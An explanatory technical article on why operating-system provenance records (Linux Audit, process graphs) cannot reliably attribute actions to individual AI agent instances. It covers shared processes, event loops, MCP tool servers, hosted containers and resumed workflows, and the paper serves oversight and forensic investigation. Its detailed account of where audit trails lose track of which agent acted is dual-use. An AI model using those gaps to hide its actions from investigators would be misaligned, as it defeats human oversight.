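# Mismatch between operating-system processes and AI agent instances in provenance records

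## What does the kernel record, and what is an agent instance?

A provenance record is a log from which an investigator can work out where a file, a message or an action on a computer came from. Operating systems have kept such logs for years, and they describe processes, files and network connections. Records of AI agents, which are programs that let a language model choose their next steps, describe conversations, tool calls and delegation. Both kinds of record can cover the same run, but processes and agents may not match one to one. A log entry may show that process 3538 opened a file, but if several agents run inside that process, the entry does not identify which agent was responsible. The entries for a single agent may also be spread across several processes and machines. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026), a paper on joining the two kinds of record, warns that a bad join can attribute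 one agent's actions to another.

### Processes, threads and the audit record

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, disks and network hardware. Ordinary programs can use these only by making requests to the kernel, called system calls, for example to open a file or connection, send data or start another program. This makes the kernel a natural place to log these actions.

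A process is a running program with its own memory. When an existing process creates a new one by calling fork, the kernel gives the new process a number, called the process identifier or PID, and also keeps the parent's PID. According to *credentials(7)*, the Linux manual page on process identifiers, a process keeps its PID when it loads a different program in place of its current one. Starting a program usually takes two steps, a fork and then a load, so the same PID can refer to a shell and, a moment later, to a Python interpreter.

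A thread is one line of execution inside a process. All the threads of a process share its memory, its PID, its parent's PID and its open files (*pthreads(7)*, the manual page on threads). Each thread has its own thread ID and stack, the scratch space for the functions it is running. Besides files, a process commonly reads from and writes to sockets, each of which is the local end of a network connection.

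Linux has a built-in logger for system calls, named Audit, which writes an entry for whatever calls the administrator's rules select. Red Hat's *Auditing the system* takes one entry apart. A user runs `cat`, a small program that prints a file, on the configuration file of the machine's remote-login service, and a rule is watching that file. The log gains one event, made of four records with the same time stamp and serial number. These are the fields that matter for lineage:

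| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `syscall` | 2 | the call was "open a file" |
| `success`, `exit` | no, −13 | the call failed; only the root user may read this file |
| `pid` | 3538 | the process running `cat` |
| `ppid` | 2686 | its parent, such as a shell |
| `uid` | 1000 | the user who started the process |
| `auid` | 1000 | the login identity, which every later process inherits even if the user switches accounts |
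| `comm`, `exe` | cat, /bin/cat | the command and the program file behind it |
| `cwd` | /home/shadowman | the directory the process was working in |
| `name` | /etc/ssh/sshd_config | the file it asked for |
| `proctitle` | (hexadecimal text) | the full command line |

Red Hat's *Audit System Reference* lists a field for a socket's address and another that can hold the process's cgroup, a grouping of processes that container systems rely on. The record includes the first four arguments of the system call, but not the contents of what a program reads or sends. Grubb (2008), in *What does each audit record field mean?*, explained that these arguments are bare integers and that Audit does not follow the pointers among them. When a program writes a sentence to a socket, the general record therefore contains the sentence's memory address and length, but not its text.

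The `pid` field in an audit entry now identifies the process, but in older logs it can identify a thread. The older Red Hat reference describes the number in kernel-generated entries as a thread ID, equal to the PID only when the process has a single thread. Moore (2016), who maintains the audit code, treated this as a bug and switched the main record to the process's number. The change history for *auditsc.c*, the kernel file for system-call auditing, lists the fix among the updates for Linux 4.9. An Android developer asked for the thread ID to be recorded too, in a separate field, but Moore left that for another patch. Eight years later, Robaina (2024) converted three places that still used the thread's number, arguing that users care more about the process. Audit entries on a current kernel therefore don't identify the thread. The kernel has the thread's number available, but neither of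 Red Hat's field lists includes a separate field for it.

Moore gave the maintainers' reason for this in a 2020 exchange on the audit mailing list. He argued that threads share one memory space with no enforceable boundary between them, so treating them as separate entities makes little sense for security. Walsh (2020), in *Identifying thread/process termination*, objected that programs often give their threads separate names and jobs, and that a monitor could learn what is normal for each. Another participant, Lenny Bruzenak, replied that an audit system exists to prove accountability, that only people, not threads, face consequences, and that a person can launch a process but never a thread. He added that the question would need to be revisited if the granularity ever proved too coarse.

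AI agents look like a fair candidate for that. Audit's design assumes that a person starts programs and that those programs do what the person started them to do. The inherited `auid` field records on whose behalf they run. With an agent, something between the person and the system call chooses the actions. A thread field alone would not fix the problem, because an agent need not keep to one thread.

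Audit records can also omit details of how threads and processes begin. The manual page distributed by Arch Linux describes how Linux creates both through the `clone` family of system calls, which let the caller choose what the new thread or process shares with its creator. One of these calls, `clone3`, takes most of its arguments in a structure that the general audit record does not capture. In July 2026, Robaina proposed an extra record for those arguments. Moore (2026) asked in reply whether it matters that one field in the new record could refer sometimes to a child process and sometimes to a thread. The distinction matters to anyone reconstructing which process or thread started another.

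### From events to a graph

Analysts can answer only small questions from a single entry. To answer larger ones, such as where a suspicious file came from, they join the entries into a graph. The method comes from a series of whole-system recorders, including PASS, Hi-Fi, SPADE, Linux Provenance Modules (LPM) and CamFlow. Wong and Chen credit these recorders with showing that a system can capture and query such histories.

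*Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions. A subject is whatever performs an operation, usually a process. An object is whatever the operation acts on, such as a file, a socket or another process. An event is the quadruple ⟨u, v, t, o⟩ of subject, object, time and operation. The provenance graph G = (S, O, E) contains all subjects and objects as nodes and all events as directed, timestamped edges.

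Take an invented program, `summarise`, which a user starts from a shell. It reads a file of notes, sends something to a server, receives a reply and writes a summary. With the arrows following the flow of data or control, the kernel provenance graph has five edges:

```
shell (PID 500)      --start,   t1-->  summarise (PID 501)
notes.txt            --read,    t2-->  summarise (PID 501)
summarise (PID 501)  --send,    t3-->  socket to 203.0.113.7
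socket to 203.0.113.7 --receive, t4-->  summarise (PID 501)
summarise (PID 501)  --write,   t5-->  summary.txt
```

Li and colleagues say that one event depends causally on an earlier one when the earlier event ends at the node where the later one begins. For e₁ = (u₁, v₁, t₁) and e₂ = (u₂, v₂, t₂), this means v₁ = u₂ and t₁ < t₂. For a read, this works only if the edge runs from the file to the process, as above, even though the process performs the read. The read at t2 ends at process 501 and the write at t5 begins there, so the write depends on the read.

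Backward tracking follows such links from a point of interest towards its origins. From `summary.txt`, it reaches process 501 and, through that process, the notes, the server's reply and the shell. Forward tracking from `notes.txt` reaches the process, the socket and the summary. The recorded times narrow the search. If the program had opened a second file at t6, backward tracking from the summary would leave that file out.

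The graph would have the same five edges if `summarise` had ignored the notes and written a fixed line of text. Li and colleagues state that a causal dependency marks a possible flow and does not show that any data moved. The graph can therefore include false dependencies, which are connections that it allows but that never occurred. This is tolerable for a short program that does one job, since most of what goes into the process plausibly affects what comes out.

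### What makes an agent

Those five edges don't show whether `summarise` is an ordinary script or an AI agent. If it is an agent, the exchange with the server may be a model call, in which the program sends text to a language model and gets text back.

*Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) describes an agent, from the operating system's perspective, as a program that runs a control loop, in which a model decides the next steps at every turn. On each turn, the program assembles the context (the conversation so far, earlier results and any documents it has fetched) and sends it to the model. The model's output may contain a tool call, which is a request for the program to run a command, query a database, contact a service or message another agent. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and starts another turn. This continues until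 the task is done or something stops it, and the number of turns cannot be known in advance.

In this arrangement, the model outputs a request for a file, and the process running the loop, or a child of that process, makes the system call to open it. The kernel therefore records a process, not the agent that a reader would like to find.

An agent may also delegate part of its job to a sub-agent, another agent that it starts. Steinder and Franke compare this to fork, the creation of a child process. The comparison describes delegation well but is misleading about what the log contains. A fork is a kernel operation that Audit can record, but a program can start a sub-agent by creating a new conversation in its own memory, without creating a process. As Wong and Chen note, a sub-agent may share a process with its parent.

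An agent instance is one running agent with its own conversation history and control loop, distinct from other agents that use the same model or code. The history is part of the definition because it is the input to the next model call. If an instance reads a web page containing hostile instructions, those instructions can affect everything it does afterwards, but they can affect another instance only if something carries them across, such as a message or a shared file. An agent's history is roughly like a process's private memory, except that the application rather than the kernel keeps histories separate.

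Conversation history alone is not enough to identify an instance, however. If a program copies a conversation halfway through and lets two loops continue from the copy, these are two instances with a common past. When a worker program finishes a task, clears the conversation and begins another, the new conversation is better treated as a new instance. Many systems summarise old parts of a conversation to save space, which changes the text of the history while the instance continues. An agent that its framework saves to disk and later reloads in a new process is probably also best counted as one instance, provided that only one loop resumes the history.

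Names are much worse identifiers. A model's name doesn't identify an instance, because many instances can call the same model at once and one instance can switch models between turns. The program name, which Audit stores in `comm` and `exe`, is likely to be that of a language interpreter shared by every agent on the machine. In the 2020 exchange, Moore warned against relying on executable names to identify anything in a security policy, because one program file can behave in many different ways.

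Steinder and Franke go further and argue that an agent's identity should depend on its goal, skills, tools, model or context as well as on the container it runs in. That is sensible for deciding what an agent may do. Most of these attributes are unsuitable for tracking lineage, however, because goals and skills change during a run, and two workers launched with the same goal, tools and model would count as one agent. Of the listed attributes, context is the one that distinguishes them. The proposal also gives each agent its own isolated container, but this is a design for a future platform, so the definition of an agent instance cannot assume that isolation.

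### Lineage facts

A lineage fact is a statement about origin or descent. Wong and Chen have an example in which all the relevant kinds occur. A root agent, asked to change some code, delegates the diagnosis of failing tests to a sub-agent. The sub-agent calls a shell tool, which starts a command interpreter and then a language runtime, and the runtime reads source files, writes a report and contacts a model. An investigator might want five kinds of fact about this run:

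- Who started what: the command interpreter started the language runtime, and the sub-agent's tool call started the interpreter.
- Who acted: the sub-agent, and not the root agent, was behind the writing of the report.
- What could have influenced what: a source file that the runtime read could have affected the report.
- Who delegated to whom: the root agent gave the diagnosis to the sub-agent.
- Which records belong to the same agent: the tool call, the runtime's file reads and the report all go back to one sub-agent.

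The third kind is a claim about what was possible, which the kernel provenance graph is built to supply. The second, fourth and fifth kinds are about agent instances, and the graph has no nodes for those. The first kind involves both a process and an agent, but the graph contains only the process.

Processes and agent instances do not always correspond one to one, so a simple table of names cannot match them. Many agent instances may share one process, so that a single PID covers all their actions. One agent instance may also use several processes, containers and remote services, so that its actions appear under many PIDs or, when the work happens on someone else's machine, under none that the local kernel records.

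## What is lost when many agents share one process?

Whether several agents share a process usually depends on the program's configuration. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs in a terminal. In its experimental agent teams feature, one session leads and starts others as teammates. Each teammate has its own conversation and control loop, so each is an agent instance. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, all teammates run "in-process" by default, inside the user's main terminal, but each can instead have its own pane in a split terminal window. An `auto` setting picks split panes if the user is already in a terminal that supports them, and in-process otherwise. With that setting, the same team on the same task can leave one PID in the audit log or several, depending on which terminal the user opened.

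Split panes rely on iTerm2, a Mac terminal program, or tmux, which divides one terminal into several. Under tmux, each teammate is a separate process. The February entries in Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) include a fix for teammates that ran as "tmux-spawned processes". Another Anthropic fix dealt with panes that failed to launch when the user's shell was slow to start, so the shell evidently starts first and the teammate runs inside it. cmux's *Claude Code Teams*, which documents a tmux substitute, lists the commands that the substitute has to translate, including `split-window`, which opens a pane, and `send-keys`, which types text into one. Claude Code therefore probably opens a pane and types the start command into its shell.

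Agents with separate PIDs can still be hard to trace to the agent that started them. According to OpenBSD's manual page *tmux*, a single server process manages all sessions, and other processes send it commands through a socket. A split-pane teammate should therefore descend from the tmux server, and its `ppid` will not lead back to the lead session. The server is also a shared process, because it manages every other pane the user has open. Any program that sent it a command before the teammate appeared is a possible origin of that teammate.

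Microsoft's *Agent Runtime Environments* describes a similar choice in AutoGen, the company's framework for building multi-agent programs. The standalone runtime keeps all agents in one process, while the distributed runtime spreads them over workers that may be on different machines. Developers can switch between the two without changing the agents. Solace Agent Mesh, another framework, passes messages between its components through a broker. According to Solace's *How Agent Mesh Manages Workloads*, operators can run the components separately or all in one process, with the same message format either way. An agent's source code therefore may not show how many PIDs its team will have.

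It is harder to tell how often production systems put many agents in one process. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_core._single_threaded_agent_runtime* recommends AutoGen's single-process runtime for development and standalone applications, but not for heavy loads. Microsoft (2025) gave similar advice about a runtime that AutoGen was to share with Semantic Kernel, the company's other agent framework. Claude Code, though, runs agent teams in-process by default once users turn them on.

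### Two agents in process 4100

Suppose process 4100 hosts two agents, A and B, which exchange nothing. The kernel records five events:

```
customers.csv  --read,    t1-->  process 4100
notes.md       --read,    t2-->  process 4100
process 4100   --write,   t3-->  summary.txt
process 4100   --start,   t4-->  process 4177
process 4177   --connect, t5-->  remote address
```

In fact, A read `customers.csv` and B read `notes.md`. B then wrote `summary.txt`, and A started process 4177, which connected to a remote address. The example leaves out the agents' model calls, which would add network traffic. It also assumes that each agent used what it had read and that process 4177 sent A's result to the remote address.

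Both reads reach process 4100 before either output leaves it, so the kernel graph allows every input to have influenced every output:

| Input | Output | Kernel graph | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| `customers.csv` | remote address | possible | real, through A |
| `notes.md` | `summary.txt` | possible | real, through B |
| `customers.csv` | `summary.txt` | possible | false |
| `notes.md` | remote address | possible | false |

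An investigator tracing the customer file forward would have to treat the summary as possibly containing customer data. They can check by opening the summary, though this takes time. The remote address is a bigger problem because the audit log does not contain what the program sent there.

If the agents swap only their inputs, so that B reads `customers.csv` and A reads `notes.md`, the customer data ends up in the local summary and the notes go to the remote address. The kernel log still has the same PIDs and files in the same order. Only the original run sent customer data off the machine, but no analysis of the kernel graph alone can tell the two runs apart, because the graph is the same for both.

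An event's candidate set is the set of agent instances that could have caused it, given everything known. Here, the set is {A, B} for each of the four events that directly involve process 4100. This gives 2⁴ = 16 possible assignments of events to agents, all consistent with the graph.

### How many of the dependencies are false

The example generalises easily. Suppose a process takes in m inputs and afterwards produces n outputs. The kernel graph then allows mn dependencies. If k agents divide the inputs and outputs evenly and exchange nothing, each agent has m/k inputs and n/k outputs, and a real dependency can only run from an agent's own inputs to its own outputs. This gives

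```
real dependencies  ≤  k × (m/k) × (n/k)  =  mn/k
false share        ≥  1 − 1/k
```

If four agents share one process and each has 5 inputs and 2 outputs, the graph allows 160 dependencies between the 20 inputs and 8 outputs. Each agent has at most 10 real dependencies, so at most 40 of the 160 are real and at least 120, or 75%, are false. With ten agents of the same kind, at least 90% are false. These are minimums because an agent may read a file without using it.

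If agent i has mᵢ inputs and nᵢ outputs, the number of real dependencies is at most the sum of the products mᵢnᵢ. That sum is mn/k whenever either the inputs or the outputs are split evenly among the agents, even if the other is not. The loss is smaller when one agent has most of the inputs and most of the outputs. If one of the four agents has 17 of the inputs and 5 of the outputs, and the others have one of each, up to 88 dependencies can be real and the minimum false share drops to 45%. At the other extreme, if no agent both reads and writes, every dependency in the graph is false.

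Running the agents one after another eliminates some false dependencies, since nothing read after a file was written can have influenced that file. If each of the four agents reads its 5 inputs, writes its 2 outputs and finishes before the next one starts, the times rule out 60 of the 160 dependencies. At most 40 of the remaining 100 are real, so at least 60% are still false. For k agents taking turns, the minimum share of false dependencies is (k − 1)/(k + 1).

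The errors also multiply from one process to the next. Suppose a second process, again with four independent agents dividing the work evenly, reads all eight outputs and writes its own files. At most one in 16 of the paths through both processes is real. Li and colleagues call this growth "dependence explosion" and attribute it to the coarseness of system-level graphs. Browsers with many pages open had the same problem long before agents did, and BEEP, an early system for dividing a process into smaller units, used them as a test case.

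The calculation assumes that the agents exchange nothing, which is reasonable for a server that runs agents for unrelated customers but wrong for a team whose members report to a lead. If the lead collects a result from every worker and then writes all the outputs itself, every input could have influenced every output, and the process-level graph is about right. To tell which case applies, an investigator needs to know which agents communicated with each other inside the process.

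### Why thread identifiers do not repair this

Recording the thread behind each event would distinguish agents that share a process if each agent did all its work on its own thread. Li and colleagues' definitions allow a thread to be a node in the graph, but current Linux audit records lack a thread field. A program can be written to give each agent its own thread, but this is wasteful because agents spend much of their time waiting for model replies.

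Many programs therefore use an event loop, a scheduler inside the program that runs one task until it has to wait and then switches to another that is ready, so one thread can serve many agents. Microsoft's AutoGen uses asyncio, the Python standard library that provides an event loop. Its single-process runtime puts all messages through one asyncio queue and handles each message in a separate asyncio task. Anthropic does not specify which threads its in-process teammates use.

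The two agents in process 4100 might look like this in asyncio, with `ask_model` standing for a model call and `upload` for some program that sends data:

```python
async def agent_a():
    data = open("customers.csv").read()
    reply = await ask_model(data)
    await asyncio.create_subprocess_exec("upload", reply)

async def agent_b():
    text = open("notes.md").read()
    reply = await ask_model(text)
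    open("summary.txt", "w").write(reply)

async def main():
    await asyncio.gather(agent_a(), agent_b())
```

The word `await` marks the places where a task may pause. Suppose the process has a single thread, whose thread ID is then also 4100. Leaving out the model traffic, one possible run goes as follows:

| Step | What the program does | Kernel event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `gather` creates a task for each agent; the loop starts A, which reads its file | thread 4100 reads `customers.csv` |
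| 2 | A asks its model, reaches `await` and pauses | none |
| 3 | The loop starts B, which reads its file | thread 4100 reads `notes.md` |
| 4 | B asks its model, reaches `await` and pauses | none |
| 5 | B's reply arrives first; the loop resumes B | thread 4100 writes `summary.txt` |
| 6 | A's reply arrives; the loop resumes A | thread 4100 starts process 4177 |
| 7 | The child runs | process 4177 connects to the remote address |

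A thread field would contain 4100 in all four of the process's own events. The program switches between A and B internally, and no system call identifies the task that runs next. While both agents wait, the loop makes a system call that checks which sockets have data, but this call doesn't identify the agents.

Timestamps don't reliably show which agent caused an event either. Both of B's actions fall between A's two, and if A's model had answered faster, the child would have started before B wrote the summary. Wong and Chen warn that matching agents to kernel events by timestamp is unsafe when agents run concurrently. Their one test with a real agent framework used AutoGen.

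When an event loop runs an ordinary file read, the read blocks the thread and every agent on it has to wait. Programs often avoid this by handing such work to a thread pool, a group of threads that share a queue of jobs. Any free thread takes the next job, regardless of which agent it came from.

Suppose thread 4103 of process 4100 reads `customers.csv` for A, and thread 4104 reads `notes.md` for B. Later, thread 4103 is free and writes `summary.txt` for B, while the main thread, 4100, starts the child for A. A graph with threads as nodes shows only one path from an input file to an output, from `customers.csv` to `summary.txt` through thread 4103, and that dependency is false. The graph misses both real dependencies, from `notes.md` to `summary.txt` and from `customers.csv` to the child, because in each case the data passed between threads through shared memory.

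This is worse than the process-level graph, which had two false dependencies but also contained both real ones. An analyst could account for shared memory by connecting all the threads in the process, but that would recreate the process-level graph. The audit maintainers argue for ignoring threads because no enforceable boundary separates them, and that argument holds up fairly well here.

### Delegation inside one process

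Agents in the same process can also give each other work without causing any kernel event. In AutoGen's single-process runtime, delegation from A to B goes like this:

1. A calls `send_message` with the message and B's identifier.
2. The runtime puts the message in an envelope, together with the sender, the recipient and a future, which is an object that will later hold the reply. The envelope goes on a queue in the process's memory.
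3. The event loop takes the envelope off the queue, creates a task and calls B's message handler.
4. B's answer goes back on the queue in another envelope. The runtime places it in the future, and A continues.

None of these steps needs a file, a socket or a new process. Even creating B takes only a call to a function that the developer registered beforehand. The runtime can log the sender and recipient, but that log is the application's own record. If the log goes to a file, the kernel records that process 4100 wrote to the file, but not the text it wrote.

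In the earlier example, suppose A reads `customers.csv` and sends B the number of customers to include in the summary. `summary.txt` now depends on `customers.csv`, so three of the four dependencies in the graph are real instead of two. An investigator would not miss this dependency, because the graph already included it. But the kernel still records the same five events, so the investigator could not tell this run from the one without the message. The investigator also could not calculate the share of false dependencies from the log, because it depends on messages that the log does not contain.

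Messages in Claude Code's agent teams are a partial exception, even when all the teammates run in-process. Each agent's mailbox is a JSON file under the user's home directory, named after the agent. An audit rule that watches the mailbox directory would therefore record a write to B's mailbox, and the path would identify B as the recipient. The audit record would not identify the sender, because any teammate can message any other and all of them write as process 4100. It also would not prove that anyone sent a message, because Claude Code also edits mailboxes to remove badly formed entries. The message text is unlikely to be available later. According to Anthropic, Claude Code deletes the team's configuration directory, which contains the mailboxes, when the session ends.

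### Child processes

When an agent runs a command, the kernel records the start of a child process. The `ppid` of process 4177 correctly gives its parent as 4100, but it would also be 4100 if B had asked for the child. The `ppid` is the same for every command that either agent runs directly from process 4100.

The command line can hint at which agent ran a program if only one of them was likely to run it. But Wong and Chen point out that two agents may issue commands through the same executable, and that a process serving several actions need not produce a new start event for each. If process 4100 kept one shell open and passed it commands from both agents, the log would contain only one start event for that shell. Commands that the shell carries out itself, such as changing directory or writing a line to a file, would have no start events of their own.

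An agent's end is as hard to find as its beginning. The kernel records when a process exits, but an agent inside process 4100 can finish while the process keeps running other agents. In March 2026 Anthropic fixed a bug in Claude Code that had left background shell processes running after the sub-agents that started them had exited. If a sub-agent shares its parent's process, the kernel shows such a leftover shell as a running child of a running parent, even though the sub-agent that started it no longer exists.

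## What is lost when one agent spans several processes, containers and remote services?

When one agent uses several processes, the kernel graph can lack connections that did occur. An agent might read a file in one process and write a summary in another. If nothing in the log links the two processes, backward tracking from the summary never reaches the file. This error is harder to notice than the false dependencies that appear when many agents share one process, because an investigator can check a connection that appears in the graph but has no cue to look for a missing one.

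### Child processes

The loss is smallest when an agent's other processes descend from its first one. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building agents into other software, works this way. It runs Claude Code as a child process and exchanges messages with it over a local pipe, according to Anthropic. If the agent then runs a Python script through the shell, the log contains a chain of starts:

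```
application (PID 6000)  --start-->  Claude Code (PID 6010)
Claude Code (PID 6010)  --start-->  shell (PID 6020)
shell (PID 6020)        --start-->  python (PID 6021)
```

Backward tracking from any file the script writes therefore reaches Claude Code. If process 6010 runs only one agent, everything below it is that agent's work. However, the audit log doesn't record the tool call. If an agent ran the same script three times, the log would contain three similar branches, with nothing to match them to the model's three requests. The tool-call ID would link them, but it is in the conversation, not the audit log.

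The parent link can also be lost if a parent exits before its child. Linux then assigns the child a new parent, and later entries for the child have a different `ppid`. The child can be traced to its original parent only if the audit rules captured an earlier entry. Linux also reuses PIDs, so a PID identifies a process reliably only together with its start time.

### Shared tool servers

A tool call does not have to start a process. The agent can send a request to a tool server, an already running program that offers a set of functions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for such servers. Its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the project that maintains it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

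MCP has a local transport and a network transport, and they leave different traces. In the local transport, stdio, the client program launches the server as a subprocess and writes requests to its standard input, so the parent link is preserved. But all messages share one channel, and Model Context Protocol specifies that only an ID inside the messages matches a reply to its request. If a process that hosts two agents starts one server for both, the parent link does not distinguish the agents. The specification also advises clients to restart a server that exits unexpectedly, so one tool can have several PIDs during a run.

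In the network transport, the server is an independent process that can handle connections from many clients, according to Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026). Its parent is whatever started it, such as the machine's service manager, so its `ppid` leads to no agent. Suppose that agent A runs in process 4200, agent B runs in process 4300, and both use a server that runs as process 5200 on the same machine:

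```
process 4200  --connect, t1-->  socket of process 5200
process 4300  --connect, t2-->  socket of process 5200
prices.db     --read,    t3-->  process 5200
process 5200  --write,   t4-->  orders.db
```

Agent A requested the read and agent B requested the write, but the kernel records both under the same process, PID 5200. An analyst who counts only the agents' own processes and their descendants will wrongly conclude that neither agent touched a database. An analyst who also follows the sockets will connect both agents to both operations, which falsely links A to the write and B to the read.

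The same trade-off appears between machines. Liu, Bao and colleagues (2024) present *HADES*, a system for tracing attackers through Windows networks. They warn that joining two machines' graphs at every network connection creates many false dependencies, so they join on the logon session ID, which Windows assigns when a user logs in. This method needed corrections too, because one remote login can produce several logon events with different IDs, and Windows sometimes records a new session's activity under an existing ID. A logon ID would also be too coarse to identify an agent, since one user's session can contain many agents.

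Under the November 2025 version of MCP, a server issued a session ID and the client repeated it with every later request, which kept the client on the server instance that had issued it. The ID grouped one client's calls, although a client could presumably make calls for several agents. The July 2026 revision removed the session ID. In the before-and-after example from Model Context Protocol (2026), the new request identifies its sender as `my-app`, version 1.0. Every agent in every copy of that program would send the same name. In the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026), clients only "SHOULD" identify themselves, so even the name may be missing.

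The main practical advantage of removing sessions is that any server instance can now handle any request. For lineage, this means that one agent's successive tool calls may run in different processes on different machines. The revision also requires a header containing the name of the requested tool or the address of the requested resource. A gateway in front of the servers can log this header to help match a request to a file operation, but the header doesn't identify the agent.

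A server that needs to keep state between calls can issue a handle, such as a `basket_id`, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The handle links calls that worked on the same basket, but it is weak evidence of who made them, because one agent could give it to another. Linking a server's file operations to an agent would require the client to send an agent instance ID with every request, perhaps alongside the trace context for which MCP now reserves fields, and the server to log that ID with the operations each request causes.

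### Model calls and hosted containers

When a connection goes to a provider's machine, the local log contains the provider's address and the sizes of the messages. The program encrypts the text before handing it to the kernel, so recording all socket traffic would not reveal the text. Wong and Chen note that local observation cannot reveal a provider's process tree unless the provider supplies further records, and that the same limit applies to a remote MCP server.

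This loss is modest for a plain model call, because an analyst can assume that everything the agent sent may have influenced the reply. The loss is greater when the provider also runs the agent's tools. With Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the model runs shell commands and edits files in a container on Anthropic's side, and the results come back within the same request. One exchange in the local log can therefore cover either a plain reply or a long series of commands. The developer may not have asked for a container, because Anthropic's current web search and web fetch tools start one automatically to filter their results.

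The application receives much more information than the kernel records. The response lists each command with an ID, its text output, its return code and the container's ID. But it omits most of what a command did inside the container. For `python analyze.py`, the response identifies the script but not the files the script opened. Anthropic returns only the files that a command leaves in a designated output directory, and the rest stay in the container.

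The container ID links one request to the next. Each request gets a new container unless the application sends back an earlier ID. A container lasts up to 30 days. Anthropic saves its state after about five idle minutes and restores it when a request with its ID arrives. Anthropic scopes containers to a workspace, so two agents in the same workspace can probably use one container if the application gives both the ID. The container ID alone would then not identify which agent acted, just as the PID of a shared process doesn't.

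Returned files need an identifier too. The file ID in the tool result is a better way to match a downloaded chart to the original in the container than a checksum, a short value computed from a file's contents. Anthropic adds a signed statement of origin to common image, audio and video formats on download, which changes their checksums. The statement identifies Anthropic as the issuer and includes a time, but it contains nothing about the request or the customer.

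An agent's influence can also pass from the local machine to a remote service and back. In a mode that Anthropic calls programmatic tool calling, code in the remote container can call the application's own tools. A local process then receives data and starts a child process, exactly as it would if the model had asked for the command directly, but the script that made the request is on Anthropic's side.

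An ID is of limited use once the provider has deleted what it refers to. In OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, a similar service, a container expires after 20 minutes without use. OpenAI keeps a snapshot of the container's metadata but discards the container's data and cannot recover it. An investigator the next day could learn which container an agent used but not what was in it, unless the application had saved the files.

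### Agents that stop and resume elsewhere

An agent may also outlive its process. A program built on Anthropic's Agent SDK can continue one conversation over several calls, and each call probably starts its own Claude Code process. Anthropic's telemetry attaches the same `session.id` to all of these processes, so an analyst can combine their records into one timeline, but only if the developer has turned the telemetry on. Claude Code also sends its traces in batches, every five seconds by default. If something kills the process, the unsent batch is lost, so the timeline may be missing events from just before the process ended.

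Durable-workflow systems make this kind of move routine. They save a program's progress so that another process can take over after a crash. In Temporal, one such system, a worker is a process that runs workflow code, and an activity is a step whose result Temporal saves. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Go SDK* describes what happens when a worker dies:

1. The worker stops partway through a task.
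2. After a timeout, 10 seconds by default, the Temporal service records the failure and schedules a new task.
3. A worker takes the task, fetches the saved history and runs the workflow code again with its original input. Wherever the code asks for an activity that has already finished, the worker uses the saved result and does not repeat the activity.
4. Beyond the point of the crash, the history has no more results, so the worker performs the remaining steps for real.

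Mistral AI's workflow system recovers in the same way after a crash, restart or task reassignment. Mistral AI explains that replay works only if the code produces the same sequence of operations each time. A model's replies can vary, so an agent in such a system has to save each reply as an activity result.

The agent instance survives this move with its conversation intact, but the kernel records two unrelated processes. Neither started the other, and the second may be on another machine, where it may have been running for days and serving other workflows. The second process's log shows data arriving from the Temporal service but not the agent's earlier file reads or model calls, because replay doesn't repeat them. If a step was under way when the first worker died, the second worker may run it again, so one tool call can leave file writes under two PIDs.

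The workflow execution ID, which the Temporal service keeps with the history, links the two processes. If the agent had saved its progress to an ordinary local file, the kernel graph might have contained this link, because one process would have written the file and the other would have read it.

### One agent in three fragments

Suppose an agent prepares a sales report. Its loop runs as a Temporal workflow in process 6100 on machine 1. It reads `orders.csv` and sends the contents to a provider, where the model runs a script in container C and saves a table of totals in that container. Process 6100 then crashes. Process 8200 on machine 2 resumes the agent, requests the totals from container C and writes the report.

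```
Machine 1
orders.csv          --read,    t1-->   process 6100
process 6100        --send,    t2-->   provider's address
provider's address  --receive, t5-->   process 6100
process 6100        --send,    t6-->   workflow service
process 6100 exits at t7

Provider (no local record)
container C: a script reads the orders at t3 and writes totals.csv at t4

Machine 2
workflow service    --receive, t8-->   process 8200
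process 8200        --send,    t9-->   provider's address
provider's address  --receive, t10-->  process 8200
process 8200        --write,   t11-->  report.md
```

The report depends on `orders.csv` in two ways, through the saved conversation and through the container. Backward tracking on machine 2 goes from `report.md` to process 8200 and then to two network addresses, where it stops, so it finds neither dependency.

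An investigator with both machines' logs could join the two graphs at those addresses, which appear in both. But every other agent that uses the same provider or workflow service would be connected there too. If 50 processes had sent something to the provider before t10, all 50 would be possible sources of the report, including the actual source.

Identifiers narrow this down to a single path:

| Pieces to join | Identifier | Where it can be found |
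|---|---|---|
| Process 6100 and container C | container ID | the provider's response at t5 |
| Container C and process 8200 | the same container ID | the request at t9 |
| Process 6100 and process 8200 | workflow execution ID | the workflow service |

The workflow saved the response that contained the container ID, so replay restores the ID after the crash. If the agent had lost the ID, its next request would have opened a new container without the totals. None of these identifiers is a PID, so the investigator also needs a record of which worker process was handling the workflow at each point. Wong and Chen add that a shared request ID can show that two records concern the same request, but it does not prove that one event caused the other.

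The loss grows with the number of moves. Suppose an agent runs in f processes in turn, with its m inputs and n outputs divided evenly among them, and each process takes in its inputs before it produces any output. The conversation passes from each process to the next, so an input can influence any later output. The kernel graph, without any joins, contains only the dependencies inside each process:

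```
possible dependencies  =  mn(f + 1) / 2f
in the kernel graph    =  mn / f
missing share          =  (f − 1) / (f + 1)
```

With three processes, half of the possible dependencies are missing, and with ten, 82% are. The same formula gives the minimum share of false dependencies when agents take turns in one process, because both shares count the pairs that run from an earlier stretch of work to a later one. Those pairs are all false for agents taking turns, but any of them may be real when one agent spans several processes.

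### How serverless research joined the pieces

Researchers have worked on a similar problem in serverless computing, where a cloud platform runs each of a developer's small functions in a container when a request arrives. One purchase may pass through several functions, and their containers may be gone by the time anyone investigates. Platforms also keep recently used containers "warm" for later requests to save start-up time, so a file left by one request can affect the next.

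*Alastor* (Datta, Polinsky and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs such histories. Inside each container, a collector records the system calls of the function's processes, and a proxy decrypts and logs their web traffic. The collector uses port numbers to match each outgoing web request to the process that sent it, and the platform's log to match each incoming request ID to a process ID. A central service gathers the graphs from all the containers and joins them using the request IDs logged by the platform's gateway. It keeps the graphs of containers that no longer exist, which some log-reduction methods would discard as garbage.

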